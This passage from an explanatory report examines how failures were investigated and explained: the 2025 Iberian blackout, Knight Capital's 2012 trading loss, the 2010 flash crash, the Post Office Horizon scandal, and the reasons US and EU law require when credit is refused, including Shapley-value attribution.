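The explanation depends on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Too much of it in one place raises the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, and generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it. If the voltage goes too high, generators disconnect to avoid damage.

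During the morning, power and voltage in the Spanish grid had begun to swing up and down. Operators damped these oscillations with measures that also reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within limits. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing on the findings, lists the first large losses of generation and what followed:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
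| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Each loss also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). That was 21 seconds after the disconnection in Granada. Automatic defences in both countries then cut off customers to save the grid, but they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because reducing the load on the lines tends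 to raise the voltage.

The panel found no single root cause. It drew a tree of contributing factors, much like the ones accident investigators use, and several of them concern the way Spain controlled voltage:

- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected.
- Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. If a plant absorbed 20 units at full output, it would absorb only 10 at half output, even if the voltage was already too high.
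- Some conventional power stations did not absorb as much as the rules required. The rules did not say how quickly they had to respond and attached no financial penalty.
- Operators switched the shunt reactors by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.
- Many generators had protection settings that departed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid.

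pv magazine reports that operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what the generators supplied. Like the crew at Milford Haven, they could not see at a glance a quantity that mattered more than any single reading.

### What the panel could not find out

The panel had trouble getting evidence from Spain. In May 2025, ENTSO-E (2025) wrote to the Spanish government that distribution companies and generators were reluctant to share their data and cited confidentiality. The grid operators in Portugal and France had supplied theirs on time. Some of the Spanish data never arrived. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not identify why some generating units had disconnected before the blackout. The owners of those units all said they had no fault records.

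The panel had trouble with clocks, as the Ohio investigators had more than 20 years earlier. It wrote that it could not determine the exact order of many events, because they happened so close together and not all the data were "time-synchronised with sufficient accuracy". It added that its list might leave out some disconnections. It also had to estimate how much small generation, such as solar panels on houses, had been lost, partly from one inverter manufacturer's reports. The general mechanism does not depend on any one of these details, since the measured voltages and the larger disconnections support it, but the explanation of individual disconnections is much weaker.

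These gaps matter for the dispute over responsibility. The panel said it would not assign liability and left that to the national authorities. Pv magazine nevertheless reads the panel's report as spreading responsibility among the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, the generators and the regulations. Red Eléctrica, which had a member on the panel, denied any wrongdoing after the report appeared, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. In its own report of June 2025, Red Eléctrica had argued that power stations failed to control voltage as the rules required and that some plants disconnected when they should have stayed on.

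The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for a different analysis, by the American research institute EPRI. Its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) puts more weight on how the grid was run. It says that the number of scheduled power stations able to control voltage was the lowest recorded in 2025, and that one station that became unavailable the night before was not replaced. It also counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and warns that so many can make it harder for operators to understand the state of the grid. The review attributes the disconnections to poor voltage control across the whole system.

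EPRI and the panel also differ over the oscillations. The panel's briefing describes the measures against them as successful. EPRI calculated that damping was close to zero during the periods it examined, and argues that the operators treated the symptoms, because the oscillations kept coming back. Both may be partly right, since a measure can end one oscillation without removing the conditions for the next. EPRI worked from the October report rather than the final one and used measurements supplied by Iberdrola. It says it offers no opinion on causation, but its conclusion lists what the blackout "was the result of".

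Much of this disagreement is about emphasis. The high voltage and the disconnections both pass the counterfactual test, because the collapse would not have happened if generators had stayed connected, and they probably would have stayed connected at a normal voltage. But to decide whether a particular plant broke the rules, an investigator has to know the voltage at its terminals when it disconnected and how its protection was set. That evidence may not exist for the plants without fault records.

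## How are failures of trading and accounting software explained?

The owners of some Spanish generators had no fault records, but financial companies keep a record of almost every order and payment. People have still argued for years about some failures in finance, either because the records were inconclusive or because the people who needed them could not see them.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

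On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on trades it made in about 45 minutes. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, traced the loss to old code on a single server.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split large orders into smaller ones. A customer's order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100 shares each. An old function called Power Peg sent out these smaller orders, counted the shares it had bought, and stopped when the customer's order was filled.

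| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code on its servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counting step to another part of the program and does not retest Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme, but a technician misses one of the eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 | An internal system starts sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" |
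| 9:30 | The market opens and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping |

The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag started the new function on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg no longer had a working counter of shares traded, so that server kept sending orders however many shares it had already traded. From 212 customer orders it produced more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 each.

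Knight's staff had received 97 of the emails before the market opened. Nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their screen did not show the limit. The account also collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position came from.

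The technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Orders were still arriving with the flag, so these servers began to run Power Peg too. Unlike in the A320 case, where airlines went back to older software, the fault at Knight was in the old code, and the update had only provided a way to switch it on.

The SEC does not list the records it used, but its account depends on facts that version histories and installation logs normally preserve, such as which code was on which server and when someone moved the counter. An engineer can use these facts to work out what each server would do with a flagged order, and check the answer by sending one to a copy of the old program. The main factors also pass the counterfactual test. If Knight had used a new flag, the eighth server would not have started Power Peg. If the counter had stayed where it was, Power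 Peg would have stopped when each order was full.

The SEC's account covers the people involved less fully, and does not explain why the technician missed a server or why the programmers reused the flag. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC attributes the failure mainly to missing controls, such as a rule that a second technician must check each installation. It also criticises Knight's response to an earlier failure, in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, a habit Leveson warns about.

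The SEC was more cautious in explaining the share prices than in explaining the software. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%, but the SEC says only that the trades "influenced" prices. The SEC would have had to know what other traders would have done to say how far prices would have moved without Knight.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Regulators had faced this problem on a much larger scale two years earlier. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level.

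The SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a later date). The two agencies' staffs published a preliminary report after 12 days, according to *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010). The full report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), took almost five months. Share trading was spread across many exchanges and private venues, and the SEC had no single record of it.

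According to the joint report, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a future whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

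High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and hold little for long, bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures for the 14 seconds from 2:45:13. In that time these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

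The selling program could not distinguish this activity from real demand. Trades that left almost nobody holding more contracts could have raised its target for the next minute by up to about 2,400 contracts (nine percent of 27,000). No programmer had written this feedback, which arose because one company's program measured volume that other companies' programs produced.

By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

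### Objections to the report

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, objected to the focus on one seller. It said the company's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while the company was selling, and more than half of its sales came while the price was rising. The joint report's figures support the second point, since the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

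*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, lists several other accounts. Nanex, a data company, argued that the seller never sent orders that would trade immediately and only waited for buyers. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half the seller's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price. They suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down. Other researchers found that signs of abnormal trading appeared hours before the crash.

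Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before it, using data that identified the buying and selling accounts. They grouped the accounts by behaviour and compared how each group traded before and during the crash. High-frequency traders kept trading the same way when prices collapsed, whereas slower intermediaries changed their behaviour. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

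This makes it less likely that high-frequency programs malfunctioned or suddenly changed strategy, but it does not show that they were harmless. Their holdings tended to rise and fall with the price, and selling that does no harm in a small dip may make a large one worse. The study is also not an independent check on the joint report, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the study.

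In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash. They alleged that he used a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. The orders made it look as if many people wanted to sell. According to the authorities, his orders at times on 6 May made up more than a fifth of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

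His plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not that he had caused the crash. The authorities said that he cancelled the program's orders at about 2:40, five minutes before the lowest point, and that he had used the program on many other days, when no crash followed. His orders may still have been one of several necessary conditions for the crash.

The joint report did not mention spoofing. Kirilenko and colleagues used data on completed trades, so any order that Sarao cancelled would not have appeared in it. A researcher with only that data could have explained the behaviour of every account that traded and still missed him.

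### Why nobody can rerun the market

The rules that mattered on 6 May were fairly simple. The mutual fund's program sold a fixed share of recent volume, high-frequency programs avoided holding many contracts, and Sarao's program kept its orders close to the market price without letting them trade. The people who wrote each program could have explained it in a few minutes. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) nevertheless concluded that there was "no one culprit".

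Saved inputs are enough to replay a single program, such as a flight guidance system, because the program's output does not change the saved data. In a market, each program's output becomes part of the others' input. Suppose an analyst replays 6 May without the mutual fund's sale. Within a second or so the price would differ from the real one, and the recorded orders would no longer be the right ones, because traders sent them in response to prices that do not occur in the replay. To work out the new orders, the analyst would need every firm's program, settings and holdings, and would have to predict what the people who switched their programs off would have done.

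Researchers can simulate markets, but they have to make assumptions about how traders behave. A simulation may show that a large sale could cause a crash like the one on 6 May. But no one has the complete set of rules that traders followed that day, whereas Airbus could simulate Qantas 72 with the real control rules. Traders who knew they were in a rerun would also behave differently.

The dispute is therefore about how much each factor contributed. Almost everyone accepts that heavy selling met too few buyers. That explanation was enough for the exchange, because its five-second pause worked without anyone knowing who had started the fall. A court deciding how much harm Sarao did would need a much more precise explanation.

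### The Consolidated Audit Trail

After the crash, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks each order from creation through any change or cancellation to the final trade. Global Relay's *CAT might not have nine lives* describes it as covering all trades in shares and options on US exchanges. Regulators can use it to follow an order between markets without asking each exchange for its records.

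The database would have reduced the months of work in 2010, but would not have settled the dispute, because even perfect records would contain only the orders that people sent. It also does not cover futures, so it would have left out the E-mini contracts, where the fall began, and Sarao's orders for them. It has the same clock problem that the blackout investigators faced. The plan allows brokers' clocks to be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, a long time for a high-frequency trader.

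The audit trail is operating, but its funding and scope are uncertain. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's plan for sharing the cost but left the database itself in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC then approved a two-year arrangement that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange and the brokers for the buyer and seller, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The large trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry association returned to the same court to challenge an SEC order on the audit trail. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (2026) supported their challenge.

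In April 2026, the SEC asked for comments on the database's cost, scope and privacy, as RegAlert's *SEC Seeks Public Comment on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports. The SEC is also considering whether to fund and run the database itself, though this is not expected before late 2027, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*. To save money, exchanges have proposed leaving out the prices that market makers quote for options.

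### Horizon and the missing money

In 1999, the UK's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of these branches. Horizon used the payments in and out to calculate how much cash a branch should have. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the Post Office usually treated the shortfall as her debt.

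A shortfall could result from theft, a clerk's mistake or a software error. The figure on the screen would be the same in each case, so telling them apart takes other evidence. In October 2015, for example, a branch serving Dalmellington in Scotland received £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear when the user confirmed the delivery, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The accounts then showed £32,000, so £24,000 seemed to be missing. Fujitsu searched its records and found more than 100 similar cases from the previous five years.

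Few sub-postmasters could get an explanation like this. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, phoned the Post Office's helplines dozens of times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the judge decided that Horizon had worked properly and that the losses were real. Legal costs of about £321,000 left him bankrupt.

The Post Office also prosecuted sub-postmasters itself, often for false accounting, because some had signed off figures they knew were wrong so they could open the next day. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* gives about 1,000 convictions between 1999 and 2015, while Mayer Brown (2025) gives more than 900.

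### What the 2019 judgment found

A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, which spent more than £100 million fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. He called the first version, used until 2010, "not remotely robust". He found that the second was better but still had many bugs, and that the version introduced in 2017 was much more reliable.

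Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could add, change or delete a branch's transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. In the first version of the software, a transaction they added could look as if someone in the branch had entered it. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible, which had seemed to leave only the people in the branch as suspects.

The Post Office's expert used statistics to argue that bugs were too rare to explain much of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected his calculations. A low overall error rate is also weak evidence about what caused a particular shortfall. A system that handles 6 million transactions a day and gets one in a million wrong would make six errors a day, or more than 2,000 a year. Almost all branches would have correct accounts, but an investigator who looks only at branches with unexplained shortfalls would be looking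 where errors are most likely.

Each side's ability to test an explanation depended on the records it could see:

| Record | Who had access |
|---|---|
| Branch balance and recent transactions | Sub-postmaster, Post Office and Fujitsu |
| Full archive of transactions | Fujitsu, and the Post Office on request |
| Log of known errors | Fujitsu |
| Records of remote changes, which were incomplete | Fujitsu |

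A sub-postmaster could say that the software must be wrong, but the evidence was in the last three rows. The Post Office could say that no fault had been found in her branch even if it had not asked Fujitsu for the archive. Courts accepted the Post Office's explanation for years even though nobody had properly tested it against the alternative. The claimants succeeded after they obtained the error logs, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over, and after a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, described how his team had changed branch data.

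In 2021, the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by law on 24 May 2024.

### The public inquiry

A public inquiry led by a retired judge, Sir Wyn Williams, has examined how this went on for so long. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) reports 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses who gave evidence in person, and more than 2.2 million pages of documents disclosed to the participants. The ATSB explained Qantas 72 with far less, but the companies in that case cooperated and the main question was technical.

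Williams published his first volume in July 2025. It covers compensation and the harm to sub-postmasters. He found a "real possibility" that 13 people took their own lives because of what happened to them, and concluded that senior people at the Post Office should have known Horizon was faulty.

By autumn 2026, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had not published its remaining volumes, which are to cover the system's failings and who was responsible. It is first giving the people it criticises a chance to respond. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police are concentrating on 15 suspects. They expect to set out their timetable after the final volumes appear. By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action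 on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

### The presumption that computers work

The law made the sub-postmasters' position harder. Before 2000, a criminal court could admit computer evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been working and had not been misused (Harris, 2025). The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this rule impractical because it could require proof about even routine machines. Courts in England and Wales now presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) notes that a defendant has to show only that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was not. But a sub-postmaster without the error log had little evidence of a possible fault.

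The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked whether the presumption should change. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project, replied that manufacturers and prosecutors should have to hand over error reports, update records, transaction logs and details of any remote access. Fujitsu held most of these for Horizon. The request for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 its page still listed it only as closed, and the law does not appear to have changed.

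The ministry wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, and to exclude evidence that a device merely records. The Dalmellington error shows that the two would be hard to separate, because Horizon recorded a delivery four times and then calculated a shortfall from those records. A reform limited to criminal cases would not have helped Castleton, who lost in a civil court.

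## How is a credit decision explained to the person refused?

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a US lender that refuses an application for credit to either give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. She can therefore learn something much sooner than the sub-postmasters, who had to go to court to see the records behind their shortfalls. Lenders can meet the requirement fairly easily when a credit score is a simple sum of points, but it becomes harder when the factors in a score affect one another, as they often do in learned models.

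### How a scorecard works

A scorecard is a table of points. It divides each factor, such as the share of an applicant's card limits that she uses, into bands and assigns points to each band. The lender adds up the applicant's points and refuses her if the total is below a pass mark.

The points come from the records of past customers. Analysts compare how common a band was among customers who defaulted, meaning that they failed to repay, with how common it was among the rest. Suppose 30% of the defaulters used more than 80% of their card limits, but only 10% of the others did. The band's weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two shares:

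ln(0.30 / 0.10) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Analysts then use a statistical method called logistic regression to work out how much weight each factor should get alongside the others. They multiply that weight by each band's number and rescale the result so that riskier bands earn fewer points.

Everyone in a band gets the same weight of evidence. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of someone who uses 85% of her limits. Her card use gets the same value whether she has a clean fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent late payments. This may make the score less accurate, but it also makes it easy to explain, because nobody has to look at the other factors to see what card use contributed.

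A scorecard falls between a conventional system and a learned model. Its numbers come from data, but they are few enough for an analyst to read them all and override any that look wrong.

### What the lender has to tell the applicant

Lenders usually explain a refusal with reason codes, short standard statements such as "length of credit history". The reasons must be specific. Under the rule as quoted on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

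The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, publishes the official commentary on the rule. *Comment for 1002.9* requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe the factors they actually considered or scored, without leaving out a principal one. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns it down, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

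The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

### One score and three main reasons

Take an applicant who scores 120 points when the pass mark is 130.

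| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Maximum | Compared with average | Compared with maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 60 | 50 | 90 | +10 | −30 |
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | 60 | −10 | −20 |
| Length of history | 20 | 35 | 40 | −15 | −20 |
| Total | 120 | 135 | 190 | −15 | −70 |

Card use is the main reason for the refusal if her score is measured from the maximum, because she lost 30 points on it. If her score is measured from the average, the main reason is length of history, and card use is not a reason at all, because she did better on it than most people. Both descriptions are true, since the first compares her with a perfect score and the second compares her with other applicants.

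The CFPB's commentary does not require any particular method, but the two it describes both use averages. A lender may compare the applicant with all applicants, as in the table, or with those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. These two methods can also give different main reasons. Suppose the people who only just pass average 52 points for card use, 54 for payment history and 26 for length of history, perhaps because many of them are young. She is then 14 points below their average on payment history and 6 below on length of history, so payment history becomes the main reason.

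The commentary also accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. It does not mention measuring from the maximum. For this applicant, measuring from the maximum gives a main reason that neither average would give, so a lender would find that method hard to defend under the commentary's wording. Yet *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo, describes comparison with values at or near the maximum as common practice, though it calls a middle value such as the median arguably more reasonable.

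### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among members who contributed different amounts. Researchers now use it for feature attribution, which assigns each of a model's inputs a share of the output.

To explain a credit score this way, an analyst starts from a baseline applicant, for example one with average points on every factor. She replaces the baseline values with the real applicant's values, one factor at a time, and notes how much the score changes at each step. She then does the same for every possible order of the factors. The average change that a factor makes is its Shapley value. As a formula, the value for factor k is

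φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with k) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of factors, and S stands for each group of factors other than k in turn, including the empty group. The term v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline values. The fraction is the share of all orders in which the factors in S, and no others, come before k. With three factors there are six orders, and card use comes first in two, second in two and last in two.

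In a scorecard, the order in which the factors are replaced makes no difference. Replacing the average 50 points for card use with the applicant's 60 raises the total by 10 whatever the other factors are, so the average over all six orders is also 10. In the same way, payment history gets −10 and length of history −15. The three values add up to −15, which matches her total being 15 points below the average. For an additive score with the average as its baseline, a factor's Shapley value is therefore her points for that factor minus the average points. The commentary describes the same calculation for comparing an applicant with all others.

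### When two factors interact

Now suppose the lender adds a rule that takes away another 12 points from anyone who has both a late payment and a short history. The applicant has both, so her score falls to 108. The baseline applicant still has 135 and does not lose the 12 points. Card use still contributes +10 in every order, but the results for the other two factors now depend on which the analyst replaces first:

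| Order | Payment history | Length of history |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history first | −10 | −27 |
| Length of history first | −22 | −15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −16 | −21 |

Whichever factor comes second completes the combination, so it is assigned the whole 12-point loss. Averaging over the orders gives each of the two factors 6 points of that loss. The values again add up to the whole difference, since 10 − 16 − 21 = −27.

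The lender's rule doesn't require an even split. A lender could assign all 12 points to payment history, arguing that the late payment was the applicant's own doing, whereas everyone starts with a short history. Payment history would then account for 22 points and length of history for 15. The total would be the same, but the main reason on the letter would change to payment history.

The counterfactual test does not resolve this, because it counts the 12 points twice. Without the late payment, the applicant would have had 22 more points, and with a longer history she would have had 27 more. These add up to 49, but the two factors together lowered her score by only 37. Accident investigators have the same problem when an accident needed two conditions, but they can simply list both. A lender with many factors has to rank them to identify the principal ones.

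Shapley proved that his method is the only one that meets several conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and two members who make the same difference to every group must receive the same amount. These conditions are sensible for a fair division, and a lender that adopts them applies the same rule to every applicant. But they concern how to divide the result fairly among the factors. When two factors receive equal shares, an applicant might care more about which one she could have avoided.

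### From scorecards to learned models

Analysts can keep interactions out of a scorecard or add a few by hand. Lenders also use gradient-boosted decision trees, which are learned models that can contain a great many interactions. A training program builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A tree might check for late payments first, and then check card use only for applicants who have paid late. The effect of card use then depends on late payments, although nobody wrote that rule.

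The Shapley calculation works the same way on such a model, because it requires only the model's outputs for different inputs. Nair and colleagues propose using it for refusal letters. The lender picks a reference applicant whom it would accept, then divides the difference between the predictions for that applicant and the refused one among the factors. The paper demonstrates this on a neural network, and attribution is also widely used on neural networks outside lending.

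The number of calculations can grow quickly as factors are added. Three factors need 8 combinations of the two applicants' values, but 30 factors need more than a billion. If factors interact only in pairs, 30 factors need 1,740 calculations, four for each of the 435 pairs.

The shares add up exactly to the difference between the two predictions for any model and any baseline. A poor baseline therefore produces no visible error, which can make an attribution look more certain than it is.

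### How stable are the reasons?

Sudjianto and Burakov show how much the baseline can matter in a learned model. They simulated credit records and looked at one applicant who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her available card credit. When they compared her with a broad group of applicants who had only just passed, the late payment contributed most to her worse score. They then compared her with people who had also passed but whose payment records were more like hers. These people used 27% of their credit on average, and card use became the largest factor, although neither her record nor the model had changed. A single simulated case cannot show how often this happens to real applicants, but it shows that the problem can arise between two comparison groups a lender could reasonably defend, and not only from crude choices such as the maximum.

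The result also depends on how the analyst groups the inputs. Suppose a late payment lowers an applicant's score by 20 points and a short history lowers it by 15, so the late payment is the main reason. If the model receives the same late payment through two inputs and needs only one of them to apply the penalty, the Shapley calculation gives each input 10 points. Length of history then comes first on the list. Sudjianto and Burakov reduce this risk by treating closely linked inputs as one. They combine a card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use, because any two of these determine the third.

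Analysts must also decide what it means to leave a factor out. Some replace its value with that of one reference applicant, as Nair and colleagues do. Others average over many people, and must then choose whether these people should resemble the applicant in other respects. The result also depends on whether they average risks or log odds. Credit models often use log odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Suppose an applicant's log odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4, depending on the missing factor. These correspond to default risks of 50% and 98%. The average of the log odds is 2, but the average of the risks is 74%, which corresponds to log odds of only about 1.05.

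Sudjianto and Burakov also distinguish the reason for a low score from how much a factor adds to what the lender knows about risk. Suppose applicants with a certain record have a 10% risk of default, and learning about one applicant's card use raises that applicant's risk to 20%. The odds of default go from 1:9 to 1:4, which is 2.25 times as high, so card use has added information. But if the lender already knew of the same financial trouble from late payments, card use might add almost nothing, even though the model takes many points off for it. They therefore do not offer their measure as a way to choose the reasons in a refusal letter, which have to explain the score the lender used.

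### Can the applicant do anything with the reasons?

An applicant may want to challenge the refusal or do better next time. A reason code helps most with a challenge when the lender's data are wrong. If the letter mentions late payments and she has never paid late, she knows which entry in her credit record to check. The code helps much less if the data are right but the scoring model weights them badly, because the letter need not tell her how many points she lost for that factor or whom the lender compared her with. Like the sub-postmasters without Fujitsu's error log, she may then lack the information she needs to show that the system is at fault.

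Someone who wants to be accepted next time needs to know what to change and by how much. In the original example, without the 12-point rule, the applicant was 10 points short. She can lengthen her credit history only by waiting. She could gain up to 30 points on card use, and paying down her balances may earn her some of them within months. A letter based on the average would not mention card use, because she is already better than average on it, while a letter based on the maximum would list it first. Comparing her with the average better describes how she differs from other applicants, but it may lead to worse advice.

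Nair and colleagues discuss answering her question directly, by comparing her with the nearest point at which the lender would have said yes. This would show her the smallest change that would have been enough, and the lender could limit the search to things she can change. One drawback they see is that the lender estimates the boundary between acceptance and refusal from data, so its exact position is uncertain. Another is that each applicant would have a different reference point, which the lender may find hard to explain to many customers. Regulation B does not require this kind of advice.

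### US guidance on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered the reasons lenders must give when they base credit decisions on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the regulator withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. The CFPB withdrew 67 documents that day. The law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* notes that more than one of them concerned refusals based on AI or complex models.

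*Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the CFPB's notice as saying that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final", but that the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, argues that consumers' lawyers can still use the documents in court.

Withdrawing the circular did not change Regulation B, which makes no exception for complex models. A lender that uses boosted trees must still give specific reasons and accurately describe the factors it scored. However, the commentary's two methods require a separate score for each factor, which the lender can compare with an average. A boosted-tree model provides no such score until someone chooses a baseline and a way to divide the effects of interactions among the factors. The commentary gives no guidance on either choice beyond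 its test of similar results.

### The European right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract for €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the firm had reached its result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested her credit was very good, which did not fit the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court decided the firm had not explained enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the decision concluded that the firm had already done its duty.

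The dispute eventually led to a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The court ruled that this gives them a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, mainly so that they can contest the decision. The company must provide this explanation even if its system is complex.

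An expert in the Austrian case had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough of an explanation for a customer, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. The applicant in the worked example could be told, "With 10 more points for card use, we would have accepted you."

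The customer could understand such a sentence but could not check it without the scorecard. Checking matters because the information a customer receives may be wrong, and CK was given information that appeared to contradict the decision. The court's ruling on trade secrets partly addresses this problem. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk. An official with access to the formula can therefore check an explanation on the customer's behalf, but only if the customer pursues a complaint. The Court of Justice ruled in CK's case more than five years after the Austrian decision of 2019.

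### Article 86 of the AI Act

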